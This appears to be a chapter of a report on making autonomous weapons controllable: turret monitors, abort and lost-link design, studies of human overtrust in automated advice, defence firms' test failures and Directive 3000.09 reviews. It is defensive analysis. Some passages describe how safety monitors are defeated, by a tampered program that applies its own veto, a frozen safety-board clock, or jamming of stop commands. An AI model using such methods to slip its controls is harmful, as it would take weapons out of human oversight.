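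Singletary and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate. Even if we ignore the g-limits, 14 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent. All the bad commands also came from a human pilot, and an AI controller might produce different ones.

The turret's monitor can be simpler than a jet's because a gun can stop firing, while a jet has to keep flying. Suppose the barrel swings at 60 degrees a second and the firing circuit takes a twentieth of a second to cut. The barrel turns 3 degrees in that time, so the monitor has to start cutting the circuit 3 degrees before the barrel reaches a closed sector.

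Engineers can check such a rule completely. If the sensor reports the barrel's angle to a tenth of a degree and its speed in 100 steps, there are 360,000 combinations, and a computer can try them all. It could not try every grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, because the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller for normal flight and a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the simpler design's limits.

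Because monitors are simple, they are better at enforcing limits on position than at ensuring correct identification. A monitor can read the barrel's angle from a sensor, but no sensor measures whether an object is a helicopter. To recognise helicopters, the monitor would need its own classifier, which engineers could check no more fully than the first. They can instead use a measurable substitute, such as blocking fire at anything more than two metres across. This would protect most helicopters, but it would also let large hostile drones through and would not protect a small delivery drone.

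#### Putting the veto out of reach

A monitor is useless if the software it checks can ignore it. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, using a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast against an intruding drone. They replaced one drone's control program with a tampered version that flew towards a building. At first the tampered program itself was responsible for applying the safety board's veto, and the drone hit the building in all ten runs, at about 5 metres a second. After the researchers put a separate gate between the program and the autopilot, keeping the same board and rules, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in every run.

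The test had only ten runs, and the researchers' interval for the failure rate extends to 28 percent. The simulated board also ran on the same computer as the software it guarded, so the result does not show that a real board would survive an attack on that computer.

The simulation also produced an unplanned accident. A software fault sent both drones after the same intruder, and they collided even though the safety board was active. Each drone had only one distance sensor, which faced forward, and the drones approached each other from outside the sensors' view. A turret with a perfect monitor on its barrel would have the same weakness if, for example, it lacked a sensor for the barrel's elevation.

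### Stopping an attack, and what happens after a miss

The abort command should have its own path to the firing circuit, so that it still works when the main computer is overloaded or wrong. Testers should measure the time from when the operator presses abort to when the last round leaves the barrel. The system also has to verify who sent the command, so that an enemy can't stop the weapon by sending it.

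Every weapon has a point after which an abort comes too late. If a munition dives at 50 metres a second and needs three seconds to pull up, nobody can stop it in the last 150 metres. The maker should state that distance, and testers should check it by sending aborts at various points in the dive.

A munition that misses may lie on the ground with a live warhead, or climb and search for another target. The safe design returns the fuze to its unarmed state and requires a new approval before a second attack. Directive 3000.09 has no specific rule about disarming after a miss, and it excludes unexploded ordnance from its scope. Its nearest requirement is a general one to break off the attack or consult an operator. The reliability of the disarming mechanism matters a good deal. If 1,000 munitions miss and the mechanism fails in 1 percent of them, ten live warheads are left where people may find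 them.

### A time budget for the turret

An abort button helps only if the operator has time to decide to press it. Suppose the turret detects a drone 600 metres away, flying towards it at 30 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 20 seconds. The software takes 3 seconds to identify it and the operator takes 8 to assess the picture, which leaves 9 seconds. If the gun has to destroy the drone at least 150 metres out, it loses another 5 seconds and has 4 left to aim and fire, which is tight but workable.

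If 20 drones arrive together, the same 20 seconds come to one second per drone, even before subtracting anything for the machine.

| | One drone | 20 drones, one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to arrival | 20 s | 20 s |
| Machine identification | 3 s | 3 s, all at once |
| Human assessment, 8 s each | 8 s | 160 s |
| Left for aiming and firing | 9 s | None (143 s short) |

The operator could assess two of the drones before the rest arrived. To assess all 20, the operator would need to see them when they were still almost 5 kilometres away. Ten operators would finish with one second left, which is too little time to aim.

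The operator could instead spend 8 seconds making one judgment about the whole group, leaving the gun 9 seconds for 20 drones. Or the commander could close the airspace and authorise automatic fire in one sector for five minutes. A person makes a real decision in both cases but doesn't check each target. If a friendly helicopter is flying among the drones, its safety depends on the monitor and the classifier. A company that advertises human approval of every shot should have to state how many simultaneous drones its figure is based on.

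### How well people supervise machines

In the coastal simulation, the researchers also fed the software forged radar, radio and camera data about a drone that did not exist. The software confirmed a threat in all ten runs, and only the human supervisor's refusal stopped the mission. But that refusal was scripted, and a real supervisor would have been looking at the same forged data.

The closest military experiment is reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, sorted aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shapes of their wings and tails. They had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, similar to the turret operator's 8, and parts of the aircraft were sometimes hidden. In most rounds, cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in some rounds.

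On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with such advice, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent. This figure is probably misleading because it seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four rounds out of nine, so there should be about 524 easier trials with AI advice in total. The researchers counted 516.

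The cadets were volunteers in a survey, and the comparison group had answered three years earlier. The experiment also didn't measure whether people notice an error when nothing prompts them to look.

Civilians did much worse in a harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed people eight images, each marked as enemy or civilian, for 0.65 seconds each, then asked how one of them had been marked. A robot that had told participants it could be wrong then agreed or disagreed with their answers at random. In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their answers in 58 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, with 423 participants, they reversed their answers in 67 percent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

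Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate a real military procedure. Their participants could check the robot's opinion only against a vague memory, whereas the cadets, at least on the easier rounds, could compare the advice with the aircraft's features. The turret's screen should therefore show the camera picture and the transponder reply as well as the word "hostile".

Explanations written by the machine may not help people supervise it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people supervising drones understood 62.5 percent of the mission's status when a drone had made the right decision and 23 percent when it had made a wrong one. The researchers concluded that the explanations had made people more inclined to believe the drones. Five domain experts also accepted a drone's false report that a person was present.

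Experience reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a buyer would accept from a turret, but rarer errors could easily be harder to catch.

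#### When the machine is better than its supervisor

Human review can also make a good machine's decisions less accurate. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) had 129 people view pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judge whether each pair showed the same person. People were right 65 percent of the time alone and 79 percent with help from a machine that was right 92 percent of the time. They would have done better by always agreeing with it. People changed their answers more often after 2 seconds than after 10, but Hua and colleagues found no clear evidence that people with less time accepted more of the machine's errors. The machine made only two errors at each viewing time, so the test could easily have missed such an effect.

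An operator's powers determine which mistakes they can make. A turret operator who can only veto shots may wrongly let hostile drones through, but cannot add a wrongful engagement. An operator who can also order the gun to fire can do both. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

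#### Long watches

Attention also fades, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of research on this, beginning with experiments Mackworth published in 1948. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* reports that people's detection of rare signals on a simulated radar display declined markedly within the first 30 minutes. Air traffic controllers respond more slowly when automation handles the routine work, according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*.

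A reliable turret makes the operator's job harder in this respect. If the turret just meets its requirement, the operator gets one chance to prevent a wrongful engagement every 250 days, or every 750 eight-hour shifts. Similarly, Navy analysts who search sonar data for mines and other threats may go through entire sets of data without finding one, according to *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*.

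Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments support that. A safety case may include the operator as a safeguard, but only with a success rate that testers have measured with real crews, late in a shift, on errors the crews did not expect.

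### When the radio link fails

Designers can build a remote stop in two ways. The weapon can require a continuous permission signal and stop if it loses that signal, or it can keep operating until it receives a stop signal. An enemy with a jammer can easily disable the first kind of weapon and can prevent operators from stopping the second.

The U.S. Department of Defense counts jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of "failure", and requires designers to minimise the consequences of such failures. A weapon that stops firing whenever it loses its communications link may be safe, but it would not do its job.

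Connecting the turret to the operator's console by cable can mostly avoid the dilemma. If the cable breaks during a raid and the turret holds fire, people at the base could die. The turret might therefore fall back to shooting only at small, approaching objects within 200 metres, and the barrel limits would still apply.

For a flying weapon, a sensible compromise is a permission that expires. A munition that loses its link could have up to 30 seconds to finish attacking a target that a person had already approved, but could not choose a new one. Borghoff and colleagues tested expiry in their simulation. Each confirmation of a threat lasted 10 seconds, and a camera kept renewing it while the intruder was in view. Approvals given within 10 seconds of the first confirmation launched a mission in every run, while those given after 20 seconds never did because the confirmation had expired. The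 researchers note that the expiry time also limits how long a person can deliberate, so designers need to set it together with the time budget.

Aircraft can be built to keep operating without a communications link. *GURU* (2026) reports that DARPA's CODE programme had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. Whether the aircraft should be allowed to fire under those conditions is a separate decision that needs its own test results.

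An attacker could also exploit the safety board's clock. In the coastal simulation, holding the clock at zero made every sensor reading look invalid, and the board grounded a healthy vehicle in all ten runs. Freezing the clock at a plausible time made the board keep treating the last readings as valid after sensors stopped reporting. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the board its own tamper-resistant timer, which would prevent both problems.

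Testers should cut the operator's link to the weapon before it selects a target, after an operator approves one, and in the last seconds of an attack. They should also restore the link halfway through an attack, because a weapon that resumes an old attack when it reconnects may be acting on outdated information. An opposing team should then try to stop the weapon by jamming alone, and testers should record how often the team succeeds and what equipment it needed.

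### Logs that let investigators reconstruct an attack

After a wrongful engagement, investigators need to know whether the classifier, the monitor or the operator failed. For each vehicle's task, the software in the coastal simulation keeps a record that leads back through the mission, the approval and the confirmed threat to the original sensor readings. The record also identifies the supervisor who gave the approval.

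The one flaw in that chain was that the software stamped a confirmed threat with the time of confirmation, not the time of the underlying observations, so evidence about two seconds old could look new. A drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres in that time. The turret's log should therefore record when each sensor reading was taken, along with the software version, the limits in force, what the operator's screen displayed, and every button press.

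*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which covers people working with drone swarms in emergencies, includes a good question for buyers, which is whether a log is meant for debugging, training, incident review or evidence. A log that the maker can edit may be fine for debugging, but evidence requires a copy that the maker can't alter. A loitering munition destroys its own memory on impact, so it has to transmit its records first, which it can't do if it is jammed.

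### Control tests and pass criteria

The numbers in this list are invented, but a programme should set real ones before testing starts. The test of behaviour after a miss applies to the munition, and the other tests apply to the turret.

| Control | What testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | Command fire into closed sectors, with the barrel moving at every speed | No firing signal in 3,000 attempts |
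| Time limit | Let permission expire during an engagement, then repeat with the main clock frozen | No round later than 0.5 s after expiry |
| Monitor | Replace the main software with a program that tries to break every limit | No forbidden command reaches the gun |
| Abort | Press stop at random moments while 30 drones are in view | Last round within 0.5 s in all 300 attempts |
| Lost link | Cut and restore the link at each phase | The specified behaviour every time, and a new approval before any new target |
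| Jamming | Let an opposing team jam and send false signals during a raid | At least 90% of the hostile drones stopped that the turret stops without jamming |
| After a miss | Make inert munitions miss | Fuze safe within 2 s and no second attack without approval |
| Operator | Insert wrongly labelled friendly aircraft late in ordinary shifts | All 29 of 29 stopped in time |
| Log | Give outside investigators the records of 20 engagements | Correct reconstruction of all 20 |

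The 300 timely aborts would show that the command fails less than about 1 percent of the time, and the 29 successes would show that crews catch at least 90 percent of such errors. The experiments suggest that many crews would fail that test, and the turret's safety case would then have to rely less on the operator.

Testers should run the lost-link and jamming tests on the same software version and settings. Otherwise the maker could pass both by making the turret hold fire readily in one test and rarely in the other.

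## What defence companies' test records show

Before running any of these tests, a buyer can look at how a company's earlier machines performed. Reporters have written a lot about Anduril, an American company that makes the Altius drones, the YFQ-44A drone wingman (which it calls the Fury) and Lattice, software that lets an operator command many machines at once. In late November 2025, the Wall Street Journal and Reuters published accounts of its failures within a day of each other. The company replied in an essay, admitting that "we do fail … a lot", as Chomsky reported in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

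### Anduril's failures, by cause

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that ran on Anduril's Lattice software. More than a dozen rejected their commands and idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The Wall Street Journal's article, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes the stopped boats as a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them ashore through the night, finishing at 9 the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors listed safety violations and accused Anduril of "misguidances". They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said its people had handled the exercise safely. Anduril says a software fault stopped the boats and that it fixed the fault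 before testing resumed.

RazomUA's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that the boats entered a fail-safe mode. Idling is a reasonable fail-safe state for one boat in open water, and much better than continuing at speed, but it is a poor one when a dozen boats stop together among other vessels. The boats probably stopped together because they shared the same software, so testing the fail-safe state on a single boat would not have revealed the problem.

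Anduril caught another software fault before it did any harm. Routine checks showed that the launch tube for an Altius drone was recoiling in a way that looked unsafe. The company paused the demonstration, found the fault and flew the drone two days later.

Two other failures were mechanical. In January 2025 a Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril blamed a rotor and says it has fixed the problem. In August 2025 a nail damaged the Fury's engine during a ground run. The next month company officials told reporters that the jet was late because they wanted its first flight to be semi-autonomous, as Defense One reported in *Anduril blames CCA delay on push for ‘semi-autonomous’ first flight* (2025). That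 may well have been true, but a buyer who heard only this explanation would not have known about the engine damage.

Some crashes have no public explanation. In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled down soon afterwards in a separate test. Neither Reuters nor Chomsky gives a cause. A bad release, a broken wing and a software error would each need a different repair and have different implications for the drones Anduril had already delivered to Taiwan. In August 2025 an Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire. The Daily Upside gives no cause for that crash either.

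In Ukraine the main problem was Russian jamming. Anduril sent about 40 of its original Ghost drones early in the war. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could throw them off course. About 100 Altius drones followed in 2023. According to RazomUA, they often lost their radio links and failed to hit targets, and Ukraine's security service, the SBU, gave up on them in 2024. Anduril says that jamming limited many drones to hit rates of 10 to 15 percent early in the war, and that Ukraine still uses the Altius. Both accounts could be right, because more than one Ukrainian service has received the drones. Britain's defence ministry says that Ukraine's navy is satisfied with a later batch.

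Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, gave another reason in Garfinkle's *Inside Anduril* (2026). He said the company had designed the Altius to launch from aircraft, but Ukraine turned out to need something cheap that launches from land. This would be a failure of validation, even if the drone met its specification.

The AI-written notes in the OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classify the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems. But a faulty rotor would have brought down a remotely piloted drone too. No weapon was reported to have attacked the wrong target in any of these cases. The cases are useful evidence of how carefully the company builds and tests, but very weak evidence of how often its software would choose the wrong target.

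### Failures at other companies

Anduril's competitors had accidents in Navy tests during the same months. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a demonstration off California. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats, Jeans reported for Reuters. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain survived and declined medical attention.

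A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error combined with software failures, including a communication breakdown between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. Suppliers can miss this kind of fault even if each tests its own product thoroughly, because it appears only when the two are connected.

The Pentagon unit that had bought the technology then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an older contractor that provided autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris says it stands behind the software's safety, and Jeans does not report that the software caused either accident. General Atomics, another established firm, lost a drone wingman to an autopilot error in April 2026, so experienced companies seem to have these failures too.

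Shield AI, a newer company, makes the V-BAT, a vertical-takeoff drone that costs about $1 million. Two people told Reuters that crashes in testing and training destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet within 18 months (Jeans, *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, 2026). One crash started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres. In February 2026 the company announced that it was pausing flights for several weeks to look for the causes.

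The company responded that mishaps are common for this kind of drone and that the V-BAT has flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Those hours do not make the losses look much better. Even if the company's own fleet had flown all 18,000 hours in those 18 months, it would have lost at least one drone per 360 hours on average. Some of the hours were flown in earlier years, so the true interval was shorter.

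A V-BAT propeller also partly severed a US Navy official's fingers during a test. Shield AI then redesigned the landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. On 12 May 2026, during a company training exercise off Texas, a V-BAT propeller severed two of a Romanian Navy official's fingers and fractured a third. Shield AI blames a breach of safety procedures but has not said what the breach was. Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Even if someone did break a rule, the design would still be in question, because the Pentagon's system safety standard ranks design changes above signs and procedures, which people can fail to follow.

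Jacob Miller, a former product manager, alleges that Shield AI fired him for raising safety concerns and that it obscured technical flaws to win sales. The company says his claims lack merit. Reports like these depend on who is willing to talk to a journalist, so counting them is a bad way to rank companies such as Anduril, Shield AI and Germany's Helsing.

### Results and orders in 2026

Both companies have continued to win orders. In March 2026 Anduril signed an Army deal worth up to $20 billion over ten years, and it expects 2026 revenue of $4.3 billion, up from $2.2 billion in 2025. The Navy is adding $150 million to develop Shield AI's X-BAT, an uncrewed fighter jet, as Williams reported in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (2026). Trevithick's *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development* (2026) calls the timeline for making it operational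 "extremely ambitious". But Anduril left its Seattle shipyard after the Navy cancelled an uncrewed warship programme and omitted the company from a new warship list, as Cook reported in *Anduril exits Seattle shipyard following canceled Navy program* (2026).

The companies have also had successes. The Navy chose Anduril to develop a large underwater drone after the longest demonstration yet of a vessel of that type (Fletcher, 2026, *US Navy partners with Anduril to develop XL underwater vessel*). By September the Fury had flown alongside F-35s (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). A boat from Saronic, one of the companies in the 2025 collision, rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz (Altman, 2026, *Navy’s Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*).

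Naval News' *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Integrated VAone and Lattice USV Autonomy* (2026) describes an October 2026 drone boat demonstration off California, in which Anduril and the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai ran Lattice. This is the success most relevant to the 2025 boat failure. The software worked, which is encouraging, but a demonstration by its makers is weak evidence that 30 boats would now launch together without trouble. The Navy would have to repeat the 30-boat launch to find out.

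### The argument for failing often

Anduril says that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and that failures are an essential part of progress. There is a good statistical argument for this view of failure. A fault that brings down one flight in 100 has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in 20 flights, but a 95 percent chance of appearing in 300. A company that flies 300 times will therefore probably have more crashes than one that flies 20 times, but fewer undiscovered faults.

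Engineers can also choose conditions that are likely to break the drone, such as a very steep dive or heavy jamming. If a company reports no failures, either its product is extraordinarily good or its tests are too easy, and the second is much more likely early in development. Punishing every crash would encourage companies to run easy tests.

Supporters of Anduril add examples from the Cold War. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure* reports that a Thor missile exploded just above its launch pad in 1957, and that engineers applied what they learned from Thor's problems to the very successful Minuteman. The CIA's Corona spy satellites failed 12 times before one returned film. Hart, who wrote a book with the technology chief of the software company Palantir, argues that an explosion on the test range is better than one on the battlefield.

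These examples show that a programme can fail many times and still succeed, but not how often that happens, because they leave out the missiles that blew up just as often and never worked. The Cold War machines also did not have to tell an enemy from a bystander. It is obvious when a satellite fails to return its film, but a flaw that makes a target recogniser misidentify gliders can go unnoticed for years, until a glider flies past.

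### Where the argument stops

WIRED's *Anduril Wants to Own the Future of War Tech* draws on interviews with 37 current and former employees and contractors. One former worker said that Altius tests came so close together that engineers sometimes had not processed the data from one before they ran the next. If so, the company was not learning all it could from its crashes. Anduril declined to answer WIRED's questions about specific incidents, but said that some of the claims were inaccurate or misleading and that the reporting relied heavily on former employees.

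The argument also assumes that nobody is standing nearby. It works for the explosion of an Anduril rocket motor on a test stand in Mississippi in June 2026. The safety systems worked, the blast hurt nobody, and most of the damage was to the stand, according to Popa's *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site* (2026). The argument works less well for the Hohenfels crash, because soldiers were close by. Anduril argues that large exercises are the right place to discover problems between different companies' systems. That is reasonable, but participants then need the same protection as on a range, with clear distances, a tested stop command and a plan for what to do if a dozen boats stop at once.

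Weapons can reach the battlefield with faults that testers have already found. Schimpf told Garfinkle that he asks customers whether they want a product as it is or would rather wait another year, and that the answer is almost always "I'll take what you got right now." Customers at war may be right to say this, but they can choose sensibly only if the company gives them a list of known faults. With an autonomous weapon, some of the risk also falls on civilians, who have no say in the decision.

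In its essay, Anduril argues for "an 85 percent solution" delivered today over a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether 85 percent is enough depends on what the company is measuring. A turret that stopped 85 percent of hostile drones might be worth having at the air base, but one that held fire for 85 percent of harmless objects would shoot at six of the 40 that come within range every day.

#### Totals without success rates

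A company spokesperson told Reuters that the Altius had flown "more than 2,000 hours" before the Florida crashes, but did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not find out how many had failed. The total alone doesn't give a crash rate, which would be one every 1,000 hours if there had been two crashes and one every 20 hours if there had been 100. It also doesn't separate hours spent circling from dives at a target, which take seconds and are much harder.

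Anduril also called the reported failures a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. This compares the failures journalists discovered with all the tests the company ran. The company itself says it fails a lot, so the real number of failures must be considerably higher.

Anduril's figures for the Ghost X are more useful because they include the number of flights. One Army brigade flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties. If the crash at Hohenfels was the only one in those sorties, the true crash rate is probably below about 1.2 percent per sortie. The company also says the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without the drone, but this figure means little unless the company explains how it measured effectiveness.

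Accounts of successes often have the same gap. *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), an Anduril press release published by Seapower, states that a sonar connected to Anduril's equipment "consistently detected, tracked, and classified" underwater drones. A buyer would want to know how many drones passed the sonar, how many it missed, and how often it mistook a whale for a drone.

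### What companies know and what they lack

A company can record every sensor reading and command during a flight, replay the flight in simulation with one setting changed, and send out a fix within days. Anduril also pays to keep engineers in Ukraine, where they work beside military units and collect data. The company says it substantially redesigned the Ghost after Ukrainian feedback, and that the resulting Ghost X met new performance standards in Ukraine and in US government electronic warfare tests.

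Combat feedback is valuable because a company cannot design against jamming it doesn't know about. Intelligence about enemy jammers and decoys is often classified, and a supplier may see only part of it. Combat provides the missing information, but troops relying on the drone can be harmed when it fails. Defending the first Ghost, Anduril's spokesperson said that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at the start of the war. That is probably a fair defence, and it is also a good reason not to accept any company's own jamming tests as sufficient.

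Feedback from the front is also incomplete. Engineers will hear complaints from the crew when a drone misses its target, but they may never learn that one hit the wrong vehicle behind enemy lines, particularly if jamming had cut its link.

Defence companies' own staff normally run the tests at company sites. Garfinkle watched Anduril launch an Altius drone at its site in Texas. Nothing happened on the first countdown, but the team fixed the problem and the drone took off on the next try. Such problems are ordinary in testing, but a crew in combat may not have the designers there to help. Anduril also sends field teams to work with its air defence systems at threatened US bases, so those teams may account for some of the systems' success.

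In one set of Fury flights, according to Janes, members of the Air Force's experimental unit loaded and unloaded weapons, carried out the checks, and launched and recovered the aircraft every day. These flights are better evidence that a military unit can operate the Fury than flights by Anduril's engineers. But an experimental unit has unusual skill and interest in new equipment, so ordinary squadrons may do worse.

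A company's tests of its own weapons are not independent, because the company decides which tests to run, which to count and which to publish, and it gains from a favourable result. This is a reason for independent testers to repeat the important trials, even when nobody suspects the company of cheating.

### Contracts, data rights and investors

Many traditional military contracts reimburse a company's costs and add a fee, so the government pays for testing and a delay costs the company little. Anduril promised to develop its technology first and then sell it, according to Albergotti's *Anduril CEO* (2025). The company told a House committee that it was "spending our own money". This gives it a good reason to find faults early and drop designs that don't work.

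A company that spends its own money also has a reason to keep tests short, because it pays for each extra month of trials and earns nothing from the product until it sells. Confirming the turret's limit of 1 wrongful engagement in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a wrongful engagement. If the customer will buy after 300, the company would pay for the other 29,700 itself, and a competitor that skipped them could offer a lower price. The buyer can remove this incentive by requiring the trials from every bidder or paying for them separately.

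Sacra's *Product-first defense startup playbook*, a page of investor research, describes Anduril's model as selling a product while keeping ownership of the technology. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its code from competitors, but a government that buys the turret without rights to its raw test data, simulator and interfaces risks the kind of year-long negotiation that has delayed Air Force testers. The contract should list the data, because the buyer has the most bargaining power before signing.

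Investors also create deadlines. Anduril's valuation roughly doubled to $61 billion by May 2026, according to MiGFlug's *Anduril and the Fury*, and Schimpf told Albergotti that he was considering selling shares to the public. A bad test result just before a funding round could be very expensive. WIRED describes pressures at Anduril that would make it easier to hide a dangerous weapon fault, though reporters have not shown that the company hid one for financial reasons. People from two Anduril sites said it became difficult to give managers bad news without fear of retaliation. After an engineer burned his hand at the rocket motor factory, investigators told employees that schedule pressure may have contributed, though one person familiar with the findings disputes that it was a significant cause.

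In August 2025 the company held a ribbon-cutting for the factory's mass-production building, with a US senator on stage. According to WIRED, black curtains hid the building, where only about half the required equipment was installed and working. A former Pentagon official who had overseen a grant to the factory called its troubles "normal growing pains" and had never believed the company's schedule. This evidence suggests that buyers should not treat a public ceremony or a delivery date as a sign that a product is ready. Most of it concerns factories and management, so it does not establish that the targeting software is bad.

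Schimpf blames incumbent contractors for the bad publicity and says they will "fight dirty". They may well have helped reporters, since they would gain from Anduril's embarrassment. But the boats did stop, regardless of who leaked the story, and publishing its full test records would be Anduril's best defence against selective leaks.

Government purchases can weaken the incentive to produce those records, because a supplier that wins orders without publishing its failure rate has little reason to publish it. On the day the Altius crashed at its demonstration in Florida, the Pentagon announced an order for more of the drones worth up to $50 million. The order was part of a contract for "testing, training and supportability", so it was not simply a reward for the drone's performance.

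### The records a buyer should demand

The company should number each trial and register it with the buyer before the trial starts, so that the company cannot later leave out one that went badly. The record should include aborted trials. For every trial, it should give the exact software version and settings, the conditions, each time a person intervened, who operated the weapon, and whether company engineers helped.

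Suppose the maker of the air base's turret advertises that friendly aircraft made 300 passes without a wrongful engagement, which would put the error rate below about 1 percent. The full log contains the following entries, all invented for this example.

| Entry in the log | Passes |
|---|---|
| Started | 360 |
| Aborted for weather or equipment faults | 52 |
| Stopped by an operator as the gun swung towards the aircraft | 8 |
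| Completed without a shot | 300 |
| Completed without a shot on the software version now for sale | 120 |

The 180 clean passes on older versions are useful background, but they were not tests of the version being sold. If all eight interventions happened on the current version, and a replay of the logs shows that the turret would have fired in three of them, the relevant result is three failures in 128 passes. The true error rate could then be as high as about 6 percent, which would mean more than two wrongful engagements a day at this base.

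The company's advertisement would have been accurate, since the turret did complete 300 passes without firing. The buyer should also read why 52 passes were aborted. If the camera "fault" in ten of them appeared whenever a glider flew past at dusk, those ten are safety evidence too.

The company should also hand over its list of known faults, with the date it found each one, the version in which it fixed the fault, and the trials it ran to confirm the repair. The buyer can then choose a few repaired faults, recreate the conditions that caused them, and see whether the faults come back.

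## Independent testing and approval before fielding

A buyer can refuse to pay on seeing a repaired fault come back. But the Pentagon officials who buy weapons have orders to deliver them quickly, so American rules also give a say to people outside the programme: operational testers, lawyers and, for some autonomous weapons, three senior officials.

### The testing rules in Directive 3000.09

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets testing rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practical countermeasures. Testers must also look for unplanned behaviour, which can emerge when parts of a system interact.

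The amount of evidence should match the harm a wrongful engagement or a loss of control could do. This is a good principle because a turret beside a town needs more testing than one in an empty desert. But the directive sets no numbers, so a programme that flew 300 friendly aircraft past the gun could claim to comply as easily as one that flew 30,000.

If engineers change the software after the initial operational test, the directive also requires them to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features still work. If the change gives the weapon a new operating state, such as a mode that fires without waiting for the transponder, testers have to examine that state too. The same applies if the weapon changes its own operating state through machine learning.

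These rules suit conventional software better than neural networks. Retraining the turret's classifier could change how it classifies thousands of images without adding any operating state, so the maker would have to run only the regression tests.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Some autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first review goes to the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment, keeps each attack within the intended time and area, and limits the chance and consequences of failure. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

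At the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the officials look at results instead of plans. They check that the safeguards work, that trained operators can understand the controls, that the tests were realistic, and that lawyers have finished their review.

The first review is valuable because changes are still cheap. Before anyone builds the electronics, the officials could insist that the turret's abort command have its own path to the firing circuit. By the second review, the service has spent years and a lot of money, and a unit may be waiting for delivery.

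None of the three officials is an independent tester, and all of them work under the defence secretary who ordered faster fielding. Emil Michael, who holds the research post, argued the Pentagon's side against Anthropic. The directive requires the operational test office to judge whether weapons on its oversight list have met the testing standard. For any other weapon, the three officials may have only the service's own assessment.

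A weapon needs new approval if a modification fundamentally changes its intended use, for example through new algorithms, targets or surroundings. This rule is useful, but someone in the programme must first decide that the change is fundamental.

#### Weapons that skip the reviews

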